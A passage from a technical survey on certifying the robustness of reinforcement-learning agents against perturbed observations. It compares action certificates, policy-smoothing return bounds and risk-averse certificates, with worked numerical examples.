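Output bounds such as RADIAL's give a range for each action's Q-value over all observations within ε of a given frame. If the chosen action's range lies entirely above every other action's range, no error up to ε can change the action. The action certification rate is the share of frames that pass this test.

In the linear example with 28,224 pixels, the bounds are exact, and no error of up to 0.9/255 per pixel closes the action gap of 1, so the frame passes at that radius. It fails at 1/255. For a real network the bounds are usually loose, so a frame can fail even when no attack on it would succeed. The test requires the network's weights but no knowledge of the environment. Like SA-PPO's penalty, it does not check whether the action is good.

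*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews two other methods of this type. One of them, CARRL (2020), computes the lowest Q-value each action could have within ε of the observation, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If "left" could be worth anything from 6 to 10 and "right" anything from 7 to 8, the agent goes right. The guarantee applies to the network's own Q-values, which may be wrong.

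CROP, from 2022, averages the Q-values over many copies of the observation with added Gaussian noise. The average changes smoothly with the observation, even if the network does not. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that all Q-values lie between 0 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The action cannot change if the L2 norm of the error is below

σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

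where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With q₁ = 0.6, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.013. But an error of 1/255 in each of 28,224 pixels has an L2 norm of 168/255, or 0.66. To cover it with the same averages, σ would have to be about 5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise of that size would drown the picture.

### From certified actions to certified return

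Suppose a car earns 1 for each of 1,000 seconds on the road, with no discounting, and sees one frame per second. On any frame without a certificate, an attack might cause a wrong action that takes the car off the road for good. The attack changes nothing before the first such frame, so the car is sure of the reward up to that point and of nothing after it. If uncertified frames occur at random, the guaranteed return is, on average:

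| Certified frames | Guaranteed return out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 632 |
| 99.99% | 952 |

A certification rate of 99% can thus guarantee only a tenth of the return. Timing matters, because ten uncertified frames at the end would still leave a guarantee of 990. The actual loss may be much smaller than the worst case in the table, since the bounds may be loose on those frames or a wrong action there may reduce the return only slightly. The action certification rate doesn't measure how loose the bounds are or how much a wrong action reduces the return.

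CROP can reduce this gap by following every action that an error could cause on an uncertified frame and recording the lowest total reward. If each run has ten uncertified frames, with two possible actions at each, there are 1,024 runs to follow. The tester must also be able to restart the environment from each branching point.

### Certificates for the total return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return without certifying any single action. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation, in use as well as in testing. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the L2 norm of all its errors taken together. Suppose that, without an attack, the noisy agent earns at least x with probability p. Under any attack within the budget, it still earns at least x with a probability of at least

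Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For example, suppose the noisy agent earns 100 in 50% of episodes, 50 in 49% and nothing in 1%, for an average of 74.5. If B equals σ, the chance of earning at least 50 can fall from 99% to no lower than 91%, and the chance of earning 100 can fall from 50% to no lower than 16%. The average return is therefore at least 50 × 0.91 + 50 × 0.16, or about 53. The guaranteed average drops to about 32 when B is 2σ and about 13 when B is 3σ.

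The proof must cover an attacker who chooses each error after seeing what has happened so far. Kumar, Levine and Feizi show that, in the worst case, the attacker can do no better than use the whole budget on one number in the first observation. That leaves a single normal distribution shifted by B, which gives the formula. The bound holds for every environment and policy, so it can be very pessimistic for a particular one. It also relies on a sample of noisy episodes, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

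A budget for the whole episode is much stricter than the limits in most attack tests. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, and the usual test allows an error of 0.15 in each at every step. Over 1,000 steps, these errors can reach an L2 norm of 0.15 × √111,000, or about 50. A useful certificate for that attack would need noise of a similar size, which would hide the readings completely. The certificate also applies only to the noisy agent, so it can't be paired with an attack score for the original agent to give lower and upper bounds on the same worst case.

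Later work still uses noise but changes the calculation or the training. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly and allows budgets in other norms. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies with the aim of enlarging the certified radius.

### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average return can hide a small chance of disaster. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify the exponential utility of the return R:

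(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below 0

For β close to zero, the utility is roughly the mean return minus |β|/2 times the variance. With β at −0.6, a guaranteed return of 1 has a utility of 1. An even chance of 0 or 2.2 has a higher mean, 1.1, but a utility of 0.76.

The agent again acts on noisy observations, and the attacker has one budget for the whole episode. Searching every distribution of episodes that an attack could produce is hard. Li, Panda and Xiang instead search a larger set, which contains every distribution within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. The worst case over the larger set cannot be higher, so it is still a valid lower bound. It is also easier to compute, because the search is over only two numbers and the rest is estimated from sampled episodes at 99% confidence.

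An attack with budget ε in the L1 norm can shift at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 of the probability. In the Lunar Lander experiment, σ was 0.05 and budgets ranged up to 1. This limit is 38% at a budget of 0.05 and 95% at 0.2. At larger budgets, the guarantee may be little better than the lowest possible return.

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's result appears to justify this for L1 and L2 budgets, which the experiments use. But Li, Panda and Xiang state their method for every Lp norm with finite p, and for p above 2 the assumption can exclude stronger attacks. For example, an L4 budget of 1 allows an error of 0.1 in each of 10,000 readings, which gives an L2 norm of 10. An error that uses the whole budget on one reading has an L2 norm of 1.

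The main experimental finding is that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral agents, especially at larger budgets. This held even for certificates on the ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, the certified bound on average return rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

A simpler experiment suggests why. An agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out. A repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so if a false reading delays the repair a little, the machine is still some way from breaking down. But an extremely risk-averse agent repairs so early that the extra repairs cost more than they save.

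### What a certificate based on the Bellman error would need

Action certificates are computed from the network's outputs around a frame, and return certificates from the rewards of noisy episodes, so neither uses the Bellman error. The earlier condition that the learned action gap exceeds 2δ/(1−γ) could in principle provide a certificate, but only if we knew a bound δ on the Bellman error at every state and action, and knew that the adversary cannot show an observation with a different best action.

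Even when every observation is a possible state, δ is hard to obtain. If a state has ten components between 0 and 1, a grid with a point within 0.05 of every state in each component needs ten billion points. Checking the Bellman error at each point requires the exact reward and next-state probabilities for every action.

Suppose the Bellman error is at most 0.005 at every grid point. To bound it between grid points, we also need a limit on how fast it changes. If it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (measured by the component that differs most), δ is at most 0.055. With γ at 0.99, the learned action gap would then have to exceed 11, which is more than a tenth of the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.
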